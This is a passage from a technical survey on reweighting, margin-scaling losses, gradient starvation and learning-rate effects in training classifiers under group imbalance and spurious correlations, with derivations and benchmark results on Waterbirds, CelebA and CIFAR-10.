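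$$\underbrace{\big[p_{\text{te}}(1-q)^2 + (1-p_{\text{te}})q^2\big](a_1-a_0)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\Big[\frac{q^2}{p_{\text{tr}}} + \frac{(1-q)^2}{1-p_{\text{tr}}}\Big]\frac{d+1}{n}}_{\text{variance}} + \sigma^2$$

The bias term is the loss from fitting the wrong mixture of groups, and it is smallest at $q = p_{\text{te}}$. The variance term is the loss from fitting the accidents of one training sample, and it is smallest at $q = p_{\text{tr}}$, which means no reweighting. The best weight lies between the two:

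$$q^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}} + \eta\, p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(a_1-a_0)^2}$$

As $n$ grows, $\eta$ goes to zero and weighting the groups equally becomes optimal for a balanced test population. With more features, more noise or a smaller rare group, $\eta$ is larger and the best weights are closer to no reweighting.

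For example, take 1,000 training examples, 10% of them from the rare group, with 49 features, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $a_1 - a_0 = 1$ and a balanced test population. The last row applies the same approximation to the 200 examples that subsampling would keep:

| Method | Weight on the rare group | Bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 10% | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Best weight | 36% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
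| Equal group weights | 50% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Subsampling | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Subsampling has the same bias as equal weights but 1.8 times the variance, and here it does worse than leaving the data unchanged. The approximation probably understates its error, since 200 examples aren't many for 50 parameters. In this model the variance ratio is $2(1-p_{\text{tr}})$, so discarding data at most doubles the variance. That increase may be worth accepting in a large network if upweighting fails to reduce the bias at all.

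In practice nobody knows $\sigma^2$ or the difference between the groups, so Holstege and colleagues estimate the best weights from data. They set aside part of the training data for validation and start from the standard group weights. At each step they fit the model, calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the validation loss, and adjust the weights to lower it. The validation loss itself uses the standard weights, so that it estimates performance on the balanced population. For subsampling, they adjust the fraction of each group to keep, which allows choices between using all the data and cutting every group to the size of the smallest.

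Holstege and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer of fine-tuned networks, with five balancing methods on three datasets. Each method targets either average accuracy over equally weighted groups or worst-group accuracy, and the targeted measure improved significantly in 12 of the 15 cases. The threshold for significance was lenient (10%, with five runs per case), and only five of the gains exceeded one percentage point, with the largest at 5.6 points. Gains tended to be larger on Waterbirds, which has the smallest groups. On CelebA, the benefit for upweighting was greatest when they used only about 10% of the data. It shrank at 5%, probably because the validation set was then too small to choose weights reliably.

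Extending the procedure to whole networks would take a lot of computation, because the model must be fitted again each time the weights change. The procedure may also fail for a more basic reason. Holstege and colleagues replace random subsampling with a weighted loss to calculate the effect of keeping more or less of a group. This substitution is reasonable for a regularised last layer, but in a large network that fits all its data, changing the weights may hardly change the solution.

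## Which losses keep the weights effective?

A weight on the exponential loss shifts an example's margin by a fixed amount, which matters less as the margins grow. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, also falls exponentially as the margin grows (the logistic loss is its two-class form). In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure of weighting to this property of the loss rather than to the size of the model. If the loss falls more slowly, weights keep their effect even when the model fits all its training data.

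### One over the margin

In the earlier example of two points, the heavier one has weight 16 and the lighter one weight 1, and their margins $m_H$ and $m_L$ add up to the classifier's slope. Under the exponential loss the boundary drifts back to the midpoint. If the loss is one over the margin, the weighted total is

$$\frac{16}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_L}$$

For a given sum of margins, this is smallest when $16/m_H^2 = 1/m_L^2$, so that $m_H = 4\,m_L$. The heavier point gets four fifths of the sum at every scale, and the boundary stays 80% of the way from the heavier point to the lighter one. (Gradient descent also keeps the offset small, which moves its limit slightly, to 78%.)

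For a loss of $1/m^\alpha$ and a weight ratio $w$, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{m_H}{m_L} = w^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

With a weight of 16, the boundary is at 80% for $\alpha=1$ and at 67% for $\alpha=3$. As $\alpha$ grows, the loss falls faster and the boundary approaches the midpoint again. Weights have a lasting effect here because they rescale the margin instead of shifting it:

$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha} = \frac{1}{\big(m/w^{1/\alpha}\big)^\alpha}$$

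One over the margin is infinite at the boundary, so it can't serve as a loss for misclassified examples. Wang and colleagues use it only for margins above a threshold and join it to an ordinary loss below that. For linear classifiers on separable data, they prove that gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta^\top x_i)^\alpha} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta^\top x_i > 0 \ \text{ for all } i$$

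This limit depends on the weights and on every example, not just those nearest the boundary, but not on the threshold or the starting point. If one example lies 1.5 times as far from the boundary as another, its coefficient in each step is 44% as large under the loss $1/m$, however large the margins become. The limit therefore also depends on the number of examples in each group, and without weights this loss can favour the majority more than cross-entropy does.

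### Why the usual weights are too small

Wang and colleagues also study the test error for two classes in a very high-dimensional space, where the common class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the rare one. With $\alpha=1$, they find that the weight on the rare class should be about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. If the common class has ten times as many examples as the rare one, the weight would be about 1,000 instead of 10.

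In so many dimensions, the inputs are almost at right angles to one another, and each example's margin depends mainly on its own contribution to $\theta$. Fixing the length of $\theta$ then fixes the sum of the squared margins instead of the sum of the margins. This changes the exponent from $1/(\alpha+1)$ to $1/(\alpha+2)$, so a weight $w$ makes a rare example's margin $w^{1/3}$ times as large as a common one's. For the two classes to have equal total influence on $\theta$, this ratio must offset the shortage of rare examples, which requires $w^{1/3}=\tau$.

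For any weight within a factor of two of $\tau^3$, they prove that the error on a balanced test set is, with high probability, at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c\,n\,\|\mu\|^4}{\tau\,d}\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\|\mu\|$ is the distance of each class centre from the origin, and $c$ is a constant. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth in the same setting. The number of examples can grow in such a way that the first error goes to zero while the second stays above this limit. The theorem covers class imbalance in a linear model, without a spurious feature.

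### Experiments on faces, cats and dogs

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on two image tasks, with ten runs per setting. One used cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats. The other used 2% of the CelebA training images, in groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33. The networks trained past the point of fitting every image, without regularisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent on balanced test sets, where "polynomial" is the loss with $\alpha=1$. "Raised weights" are the standard weights to the power of 2 on CelebA and 1.5 on cats and dogs, the largest powers that still allowed stable training:

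| Training | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.6 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Standard weights | 79.3 | 80.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| Raised weights | 78.7 | 82.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Standard weights, early stopping | 84.9 | 84.0 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| Raised weights, early stopping | 85.1 | 85.9 | 61.2 | 63.5 |

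The first three rows agree with the theory, since larger weights improve accuracy steadily under the polynomial loss but not under cross-entropy. On CelebA, however, cross-entropy with standard weights and early stopping does better than any network trained to a complete fit. The polynomial loss keeps the weights effective without early stopping, but these results give little reason to train to a complete fit.

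The polynomial loss also gave only a limited gain on the worst group. After tuning, it reached 53.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy. Subsampling reached 72.1% with only 132 training images, although its standard error was 8.6 points. Combining the polynomial loss with group DRO gave 66.5%, compared with 60.4% for group DRO with cross-entropy.

### Scaling the score inside the exponential

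Another solution keeps cross-entropy but multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the group. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, call their version the vector-scaling loss. For an example with margin $m$ in group $g$, it is

$$\omega_g \log\!\big(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g m}\big)$$

Here $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ is an additive shift and $\Delta_g$ is the multiplicative factor. When the margin is large, the loss is almost equal to

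$$e^{-(\Delta_g m - \iota_g - \log\omega_g)}$$

The weight and the shift both add a constant to the exponent, which becomes negligible as $m$ grows. The factor multiplies $m$ itself. In the limit, training therefore solves the maximum-margin problem with a different requirement for each group:

$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i \ge \frac{1}{\Delta_{g_i}} \ \text{ for all } i$$

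A minority group needs a factor below 1, because its loss then falls more slowly and training has to make its margin larger. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) uses only the factor and extends the result to homogeneous networks. As with ordinary training, the guarantee for networks is weaker than for linear classifiers.

In the two-point example, a factor of 1/4 on the heavier point also leads to a margin ratio of 4 to 1. The next table shows the position of the boundary under the exponential loss as the margins grow:

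| Sum of margins | Weight 16 | Factor 1/4 | Factor 1/4 and weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 80% |
| 10 | 64% | 69% | 80% |
| 100 | 51% | 79% | 80% |

The weight works early and then fades, while the factor takes effect late. At first the factor even does harm. When the margins sum to 2, it puts the boundary at 25%, closer to the heavier point than equal treatment would. Kini and colleagues explain this through the gradient, which for the vector-scaling loss has the coefficient

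$$\omega_g\,\Delta_g\,\sigma(\iota_g - \Delta_g m), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

At the start of training, all scores are near zero, so a factor of 1/4 only reduces the minority gradients to a quarter of their size, which a weight of 4 cancels exactly.

The additive shift can also help at this stage. Raising $\iota_g$ above zero increases the starting gradient, but at most doubles it, because $\sigma(0)=1/2$ and $\sigma$ never exceeds 1. Once the margins are large, the shift acts like a weight of $e^{\iota_g}$. Kini and colleagues saw the benefit on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. After 200 epochs, a network trained with only the factors had fitted about 93% of the training images, while one trained with both factors and shifts had fitted about 97%. After 300 epochs, the two networks' test accuracies were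 very close.

The effect of shifting class scores during training fades, so Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, study training normally and shifting the scores afterwards. In their model, this works better than scaling the margins if all classes are equally easy to recognise, but can work worse if the rare classes are easier. A fixed shift for each class moves the decision boundary but doesn't rotate it, so it can correct a preference for landbirds over waterbirds but can't reduce the influence of the background relative to the bird's shape.

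### How a larger minority margin reduces the shortcut

Scaling the margins by group can change the direction of the decision boundary, because a larger margin for minority examples increases the norm needed to memorise them. In the earlier calculation, with 1,000 examples and 100 of them in the minority, equal margins favour the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise just the 100 minority examples and needs a squared norm of 361, while one that uses only the core feature needs 463. If the minority margin must be 2 instead of 1, the spurious classifier needs 810 and the core classifier needs 629.

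With both features available, the same calculation gives these error rates on new examples:

| Required minority margin | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 9% |
| 5.2 | 16% | 16% |
| 9 | 11% | 22% |

At a margin of 5.2, the classifier ignores the spurious feature, as it did after subsampling, but is trained on all 1,000 examples. At larger margins, it uses the feature in the opposite direction, and the majority becomes the worst group.

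Lu and colleagues generalise the comparison between the two single-feature classifiers. They prove that if the core feature is informative enough and memorising examples requires a large enough weight norm, some minority margin gives the core-only classifier the smaller norm. They also show that a suitable margin brings worst-group error below one half in the setting where Sagawa and colleagues proved it was at least two thirds. This is a weak guarantee, since random guessing gives an error of one half.

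They present their results as refuting the claim that overparameterisation makes networks fit spurious features. The calculation suggests only that the new loss changes which solution has the smallest norm. Training still tends towards that solution, as Sagawa and colleagues proposed.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the preference for large margins itself. It shows in a linear model that this preference can make a classifier rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even without overparameterisation. The paper's proposed losses encourage similar margins across all examples, and they reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks.

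### Choosing the factor

The theories differ on how much larger the minority margin should be. For two classes, Lu and colleagues derive a generalisation bound that is lowest when the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of class size. In their experiments with a 100-fold imbalance, a ResNet-32 did best near this value. Mor and Carmon find that the best margin is inversely proportional to class size when the classes are equally easy to recognise, and a kernel classifier on fixed image features did best near that value. For the 900 and 100 examples above, the two rules make the minority margin 3 and 9 times the majority margin, and the best ratio is 5.2.

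In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the best factor depended not only on group sizes but also on how noisy the core feature was and how easily the model could fit it. They recommend tuning the factor by hand, which requires group labels for validation as well as for training.

Classical weights can be too small even when the data aren't separable and ordinary losses respond to weighting. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) derives the weight that gives two classes equal error in a linear model with squared loss. If 20% of the examples belong to the rare class and there is one parameter for every five examples, that weight is 7, whereas the classical weight, the ratio of the class sizes, is 4.

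With several classes, the factor can depend on the example's label, as above, or each class's score can have its own factor. Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data* that factors on the class scores do not change the limit for a linear classifier with two classes. This is because both classes constrain the same scaled difference of scores, and its direction is the ordinary maximum-margin one.

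With more classes, the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10 with a 100-fold imbalance, Lu and colleagues got a worst-class accuracy of 57.2% with factors on the class scores, 25.9% with factors on the examples, and 21.5% with neither. Mor and Carmon construct cases in which factors on the class scores fail whatever their values, while factors on the examples work well. When they fine-tuned a whole pretrained network, the two methods performed about equally, but factors on the class scores were more sensitive to tuning. For spurious correlations, only factors on the examples are possible, because the network produces scores for classes and not for groups.

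### Gains on benchmarks

Kini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 epochs and measured worst-group accuracy at the end, averaged over ten runs:

| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive shifts | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative factors | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The factors account for nearly all the gain, as the theory predicts for long training. Without tuning, they gave waterbirds on land about 3.5 times the margin of landbirds on land. The best result is still below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO and a single epoch of training.

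On CIFAR-10 with many rare classes, additive shifts did better than factors. In a version where half of the classes had 100 times as many images as the others, balanced accuracy was 62.7% with cross-entropy, 67.3% with class weights, 73.3% with factors, 78.2% with shifts and 79.1% with both. The training runs were probably too short for the shifts' effect to fade. Kini and colleagues tuned the shifts and factors on the test images, so the figures for these losses are somewhat optimistic.

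Lu and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on CelebA, 88.7% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI. These are slightly higher than the early-stopped group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues on the two image datasets, and slightly lower on MultiNLI. The gains over ERM look much larger, but the ERM figures match those from full training. The comparison therefore mixes different lengths of training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the loss.

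Their comparison of network sizes on CelebA treats the losses more equally because it uses early stopping for all of them. Upweighting did best at a width of 20, with 85.0% worst-group accuracy, and importance tempering did best at a width of 100, with 86.7%. (The paper labels both figures as errors, but they can only be accuracies.) The difference is small, and each figure is an average of only two runs.

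Mor and Carmon's analysis also suggests that a well-chosen factor should make subsampling unnecessary. Take a rare class with 100 examples and a common one with 1,000, both with a signal strength of 0.2 in their model. According to their formulas, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies 27% of new examples from the rare class. Subsampling reduces this to 8%, and the best factors to 3%. In Wang and colleagues' small CelebA experiment, however, the vector-scaling loss reached only 51.3% worst-group accuracy, far below subsampling. Mor and Carmon's model has fixed features and no spurious feature, which may explain the difference.

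### A new boundary or new features

The theory of these losses mostly concerns linear classifiers, where the features are fixed and the loss only moves the decision boundary. In a deep network, the losses also change the gradients that reach the earlier layers, so the features may change too, but higher worst-group accuracy isn't evidence that they have.

Behnia and colleagues come closest to examining the features. They compare the final layer's parameter vectors for common and rare classes, both in theory and in trained networks. Under cross-entropy, the vectors for common classes are longer. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, class weights and additive shifts barely changed this difference, but multiplicative factors could make the lengths equal. In their theoretical model, the right factors also spread the feature vectors of all classes evenly.

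However, this model, like Zhao and Thrampoulidis's, leaves out the images. A network could arrange its classes evenly using either the bird's shape or the background.

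## When is the shortcut learned, and can balancing delay it?

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a small network that learns its features during training. This lets them study how a network comes to rely on a spurious feature such as the background, which theories that fix the features in advance or leave out the images can't show. The network learns the spurious feature first, at a rate that depends on the size of the minority group, and this slows its learning of the core feature. Balancing could therefore affect the features themselves if it acts early enough.

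### A shortcut that is easier than the core feature

Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it is positive when the first two numbers differ. This function, exclusive-or (XOR), is a core feature that is hard to learn because neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, which form the minority. Here $\lambda$ is the minority's share of the data and no longer a penalty strength. The other numbers are noise.

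The network has one layer of $p$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\max(0,\, w_j^\top x)$$

Each unit is active when its weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and then contributes to the score through its output weight $a_j$. Both layers train on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. No example repeats often enough for the network to memorise it, so the order of learning can be studied separately from the memorisation that Sagawa and colleagues examined.

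At the start all scores are close to zero, and every example has about the same influence on the gradient. For a unit with output weight $a$, the average push on its spurious weight is

$$a\;\mathbb E\big[y\,x_3\,\mathbf 1(w^\top x>0)\big] \approx a\cdot\tfrac12\big[(1-\lambda)-\lambda\big] = a\,\big(\tfrac12-\lambda\big)$$

Majority and minority examples push the spurious weights in opposite directions, and the factor of one half appears because a unit is active on about half of the inputs. Each spurious weight quickly takes the same sign as its output weight. The two then grow together, which makes the growth exponential.

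The core feature also grows exponentially, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The only inputs that move a unit towards the XOR pattern are those for which its weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ decide whether it is active, and such inputs are rare while those weights are small.

In the next phase the spurious feature dominates the score. Majority examples have a margin of about $\gamma$ and minority examples a margin of about $-\gamma$. The logistic loss multiplies the gradient of an example with margin $m$ by $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1+e^m)$, so the growth rate of the shortcut becomes

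$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-\gamma) - \lambda\,\sigma(\gamma) = 1-\lambda-\sigma(\gamma)$$

This equals $\tfrac12-\lambda$ when $\gamma=0$ and falls as the majority margins grow. The core feature gets its gradient from the same examples, so its growth slows too. When the minority is tiny, almost all of the gradient disappears as the majority's errors shrink, and the core feature remains small.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for a minority share much smaller than $1/\log d$, assuming bounds on the learning rate $\eta$, the width, the starting weights and the batch size. After on the order of $\log(d)/\eta$ steps (slightly fewer if the starting weights are larger), the network's accuracy is, with high probability, at least $1-d^{-C}$ on the majority and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority, for a large constant $C$. Without the spurious feature, a network of this kind can learn XOR in about that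 many steps.

The condition on $\lambda$ requires the minority share to shrink to zero as the number of inputs grows, so the theorem doesn't cover a fixed share such as the 5% in Waterbirds. But only the second phase needs this condition. The analysis of the first phase, including the rate $\tfrac12-\lambda$, holds for any fixed share below one half.

For fixed shares, the evidence comes from simulations, mostly with 100 inputs. With a minority of 10%, the phases looked as predicted. With larger minorities, the spurious weights first rose and then fell, and several units began to learn the core feature around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, using separate sets of units for the two features, but the spurious set never disappeared completely.

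### How long the core feature takes to overtake

To explain the simulations, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce the network to one representative unit, whose output weight equals its spurious weight. The shortcut stops growing when $\sigma(\gamma)=1-\lambda$, which happens at the margin

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

At that point each majority example has a gradient coefficient of $\lambda$ and each minority example one of $1-\lambda$. Averaged over the data, the coefficient for the core feature is $(1-\lambda)\lambda + \lambda(1-\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Its effect on the core weight is proportional to the square of the output weight, which is $\gamma^*$. A core weight that starts at $u_0$ therefore grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$, and matches the spurious weight $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$ after the time

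$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/u_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*}$$

One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, or 20 steps at the learning rate of 0.05 used in the main simulations. The formula starts the clock when the shortcut has settled, and it ignores the effect of the growing core feature on the margins. With $u_0=0.01$ it gives these values:

| Minority share | Initial growth rate of the shortcut | Time for it to grow tenfold | Margin at which it settles | Time until the core feature overtakes |
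|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 59 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 18.4 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 10.7 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 23 | 0.4 | 21.3 |

Raising the minority share from 1% to 10% slows the shortcut's initial growth by 18%, but it cuts the time until the core feature overtakes the shortcut by 79%. In this range, a larger minority helps mainly because the model's errors on minority examples keep the core feature growing after the shortcut has settled. Balancing delays the shortcut substantially only when the groups are close to fully balanced.

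The last row is misleading because the formula does not reliably describe real networks near full balance. The overtaking time rises again above a share of about 19% because the model ties the output weight to the spurious weight. As the groups approach equal size, the spurious weight settles near zero, and so does the output weight that the core feature acts through. Real networks do not have this constraint and can learn XOR when $x_3$ predicts nothing.

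LaBonte and Muthukumar note that discarding majority data raises the effective value of $\lambda$, and they predict that this slows the initial learning of the shortcut. They didn't test a balancing method. But with fresh examples at every step, upweighting, upsampling and subsampling all have the same expected gradient. If the groups were fully balanced, any of these methods would set the effective share to one half, and the average initial gradient on the spurious feature would be zero.

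### When the two features are learned together

The shortcut's lead also depends on how much simpler it is than the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied this with parity functions, which are products of several inputs of $+1$ or $-1$. The number of inputs in the product is the degree, and XOR is a parity of degree 2 with its sign reversed. If the spurious parity has degree $s$, the core parity has degree $c$ and there are $n$ inputs in total, the gradients at the start have sizes of about

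$$\big(\tfrac12-\lambda\big)\,n^{-(s-2)/2} \quad\text{(spurious)}, \qquad \tfrac12\,n^{-(c-2)/2} \quad\text{(core)}$$

The factor $\tfrac12-\lambda$ appears again, but complexity has a much stronger effect. With 100 inputs and a core parity two degrees higher than the spurious one, the spurious gradient is larger than the core gradient until the minority share exceeds 49.5%, if we ignore constant factors. Partial balancing would slow the learning of the shortcut without changing which feature the network learns first.

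In experiments with two-layer networks and fresh data, the core feature took longer to learn when the spurious feature was simpler, though even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The strength of the spurious feature's correlation with the label had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which learning time rose sharply. Even with 99% of examples in the majority, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. The delay matters more when data are limited. In that setting, Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

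Their explanation for the delay agrees with the one-unit model. Once part of the network predicts as well as the spurious feature allows, the core gradient is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without the spurious correlation. For a minority share of 5%, this factor is 0.19.

A network can learn the two features one after the other or together. With parities of degree 4 and 10, it relied entirely on the spurious feature before it began to learn the core one. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which add up products of increasing length, so that learning the short products helps with the longer ones. With staircase functions, the network learned both features at the same time, which is a problem for methods that infer the groups from a network's early errors.

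In both cases, separate sets of units learned the two features. One reason is that large enough spurious weights alone determine whether a unit is active. The average gradient on that unit's core weights is then zero, so other units have to learn the core feature. A small network might not have enough other units left.

The spurious units usually remained after the network had learned the core feature. Suppose that the core feature contributes $\gamma_c$ to every example's margin, while the spurious feature adds $\gamma_s$ for the majority and subtracts it for the minority. The average loss is

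$$-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma(\gamma_c+\gamma_s) - \lambda\log\sigma(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

Without a core feature, the best $\gamma_s$ is the earlier settled margin $\gamma^*$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls only to half of $\gamma^*$, for example from 2.9 to 1.5 with a 5% minority. The core feature then determines the predictions, but minimising the loss does not remove the spurious one. With equal groups, the best $\gamma_s$ is zero. In the experiments, information about the spurious feature faded during training when the majority share was about 60%, but persisted at higher shares even with regularisation.

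### Examples that stop supplying gradient

This loss of gradient from examples that the network already classifies correctly is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a class in which every example has one feature and only some have another. Even if the rarer feature identifies the class perfectly, the network learns it slowly and isn't confident about examples that have only that feature. In one experiment, all the dog photographs were brighter than the cat photographs, and the network classified them by brightness alone.

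*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) shows that a small change in the data can be enough to make a network rely on a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the crescents slightly, leaving a narrow straight gap, the network learned a boundary that used only one coordinate and ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and switching to Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary.

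In a linearised network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature provably reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. Like other results for linearised networks, this describes how much the network uses a feature, not whether it develops the feature.

Their remedy doesn't use groups or example weights. It replaces the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the scores, so an example with margin $m$ has the loss

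$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,m^2$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(-m)=\kappa m$, which gives every example the same margin, about 3.4 for $\kappa=0.01$. Once the shortcut has brought the majority examples to that margin, strengthening it further increases their loss, so training can then make progress only with features that correct the remaining errors. The losses of Puli and colleagues also encourage equal margins.

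Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured images of handwritten digits, training networks to tell low digits from high ones. Colour usually agreed with the label in training and usually disagreed in the test. The ordinary network reached 23.7% test accuracy, the penalised network 68.4%, and a network trained on grey images 73.0%. When they removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%. The penalised network had therefore learned colour too, but it had also learned the digits' shapes and was less confident about colour.

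On CelebA, a version of the penalty with separate settings for each class, four in all to tune, raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, compared with 87.8% for group DRO. The digit results also depend on tuning with the test environment, so they show that the penalty can change which features a network uses, but not how well it would work when the test conditions are unknown.

### What a large learning rate changes

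The learning rate can shift influence towards minority examples without any explicit weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network until they classified every training image correctly, varying only the learning rate. On a ten-digit version of the coloured images, in which 2.5% of the training examples had a misleading colour, a ResNet-18's accuracy on balanced test data ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%. For a fully connected network, the range was only 72.7% to 76.1%. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, well below what balancing achieves.

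Their explanation is that large steps make the scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut. If the shortcut gives margins of $+k$ on the majority and $-k$ on the minority, the loss on a minority example grows in proportion to $k$, while the loss on a majority example shrinks like $e^{-k}$. If 5% of the examples are in the minority, they contribute 13% of the total gradient coefficients at $k=1$ and 89% at $k=5$.

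The one-unit model helps to interpret these figures. At the settled margin of 2.9, each group supplies half of the total influence, so each minority example has 19 times the influence of a majority example, the same ratio that group weights would set. Small steps approach this point gradually. Large steps can overshoot it, and the minority's errors then dominate until the network relies less on the shortcut.

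Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy was closely related to the peak share of the loss from minority examples during training. They also measured how strongly individual units responded to the digit or to its colour. They report that at a high learning rate, units that responded mainly to the digit after about ten steps nearly always continued to do so, while many colour units changed. In one network they examined more closely, a large update, presumably caused by minority errors, appeared to reset a unit's growing reliance on colour.

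This evidence is mostly correlational, because changing the learning rate also changes much else about training. Puli and colleagues suggested that large learning rates work by making margins more equal. But on two datasets of digits, the ratio of the two groups' average losses was closer to one at the low rate, which counts against that explanation but doesn't establish the other one.

The timing of the high learning rate is more relevant to early example weights. On CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and reduced it to 0.001 by a chosen step. Reaching the lower rate by step 1,000, or two epochs, gave almost the full benefit of keeping the rate high throughout. On the coloured digits, they also saw the usual benefit of high initial rates when they cut the rate to a tenth after 1,000 steps. The first few epochs can evidently have a lasting effect on which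 features a network uses, although CIFAR-10 has no planted shortcut and these experiments didn't change any example weights.

### Early and late weights

The gradient coefficients from the XOR model show what group weights would do at different times. The next table uses a 5% minority and gives the average push on each feature, leaving out the size of the output weight. A negative number means training weakens the feature.

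| Stage of training | Spurious, no weights | Core, no weights | Spurious, group weights | Core, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, all margins zero | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut settled, minority misclassified | 0 | 0.095 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| Every example fitted with a margin of 10 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00005 |

Reweighting the examples from the start of training removes the gradient towards the shortcut. If reweighting starts after the shortcut has settled, it still shrinks the shortcut as fast as it first grew and increases the gradient towards the core feature fivefold. But once the network fits every example with a large margin, there is almost no gradient left to redistribute.

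It is therefore too late to add weights once the network fits the minority examples, regardless of how many steps it has taken or whether it has learned a shortcut. In the XOR model, the network never sees the same example twice, so it can reach the last row only by learning the core feature. On a finite dataset, a large network can also reach it by memorising the minority examples while keeping the shortcut. Memorising them takes a while on Waterbirds. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the network still misclassified most of the worst group's training images after one epoch of ordinary training, so weights introduced then would have had many errors to act on.

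Weights can thus change which features a network develops if they are applied early, but probably not after it has memorised the minority examples, at least within a realistic number of further steps. This agrees with Zhao and Thrampoulidis's finding that class weights help rare classes early in training and then lose their effect. It is also compatible with the maximum-margin theory, since the features a deep network learns early can determine which of its many possible end points it reaches.

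The evidence for this is still indirect. The obvious test would be to switch on group weights at different times in otherwise identical networks and compare the resulting features, but none of these studies did that. The theory also covers randomly initialized networks, while networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA usually start from pretrained features, some of which may already encode bird shape. In a pretrained network, group weights applied early in training may mainly affect which existing features the network strengthens, and a delay in learning the shortcut could matter much less than in the XOR model.

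## Can examples be reweighted without group labels?

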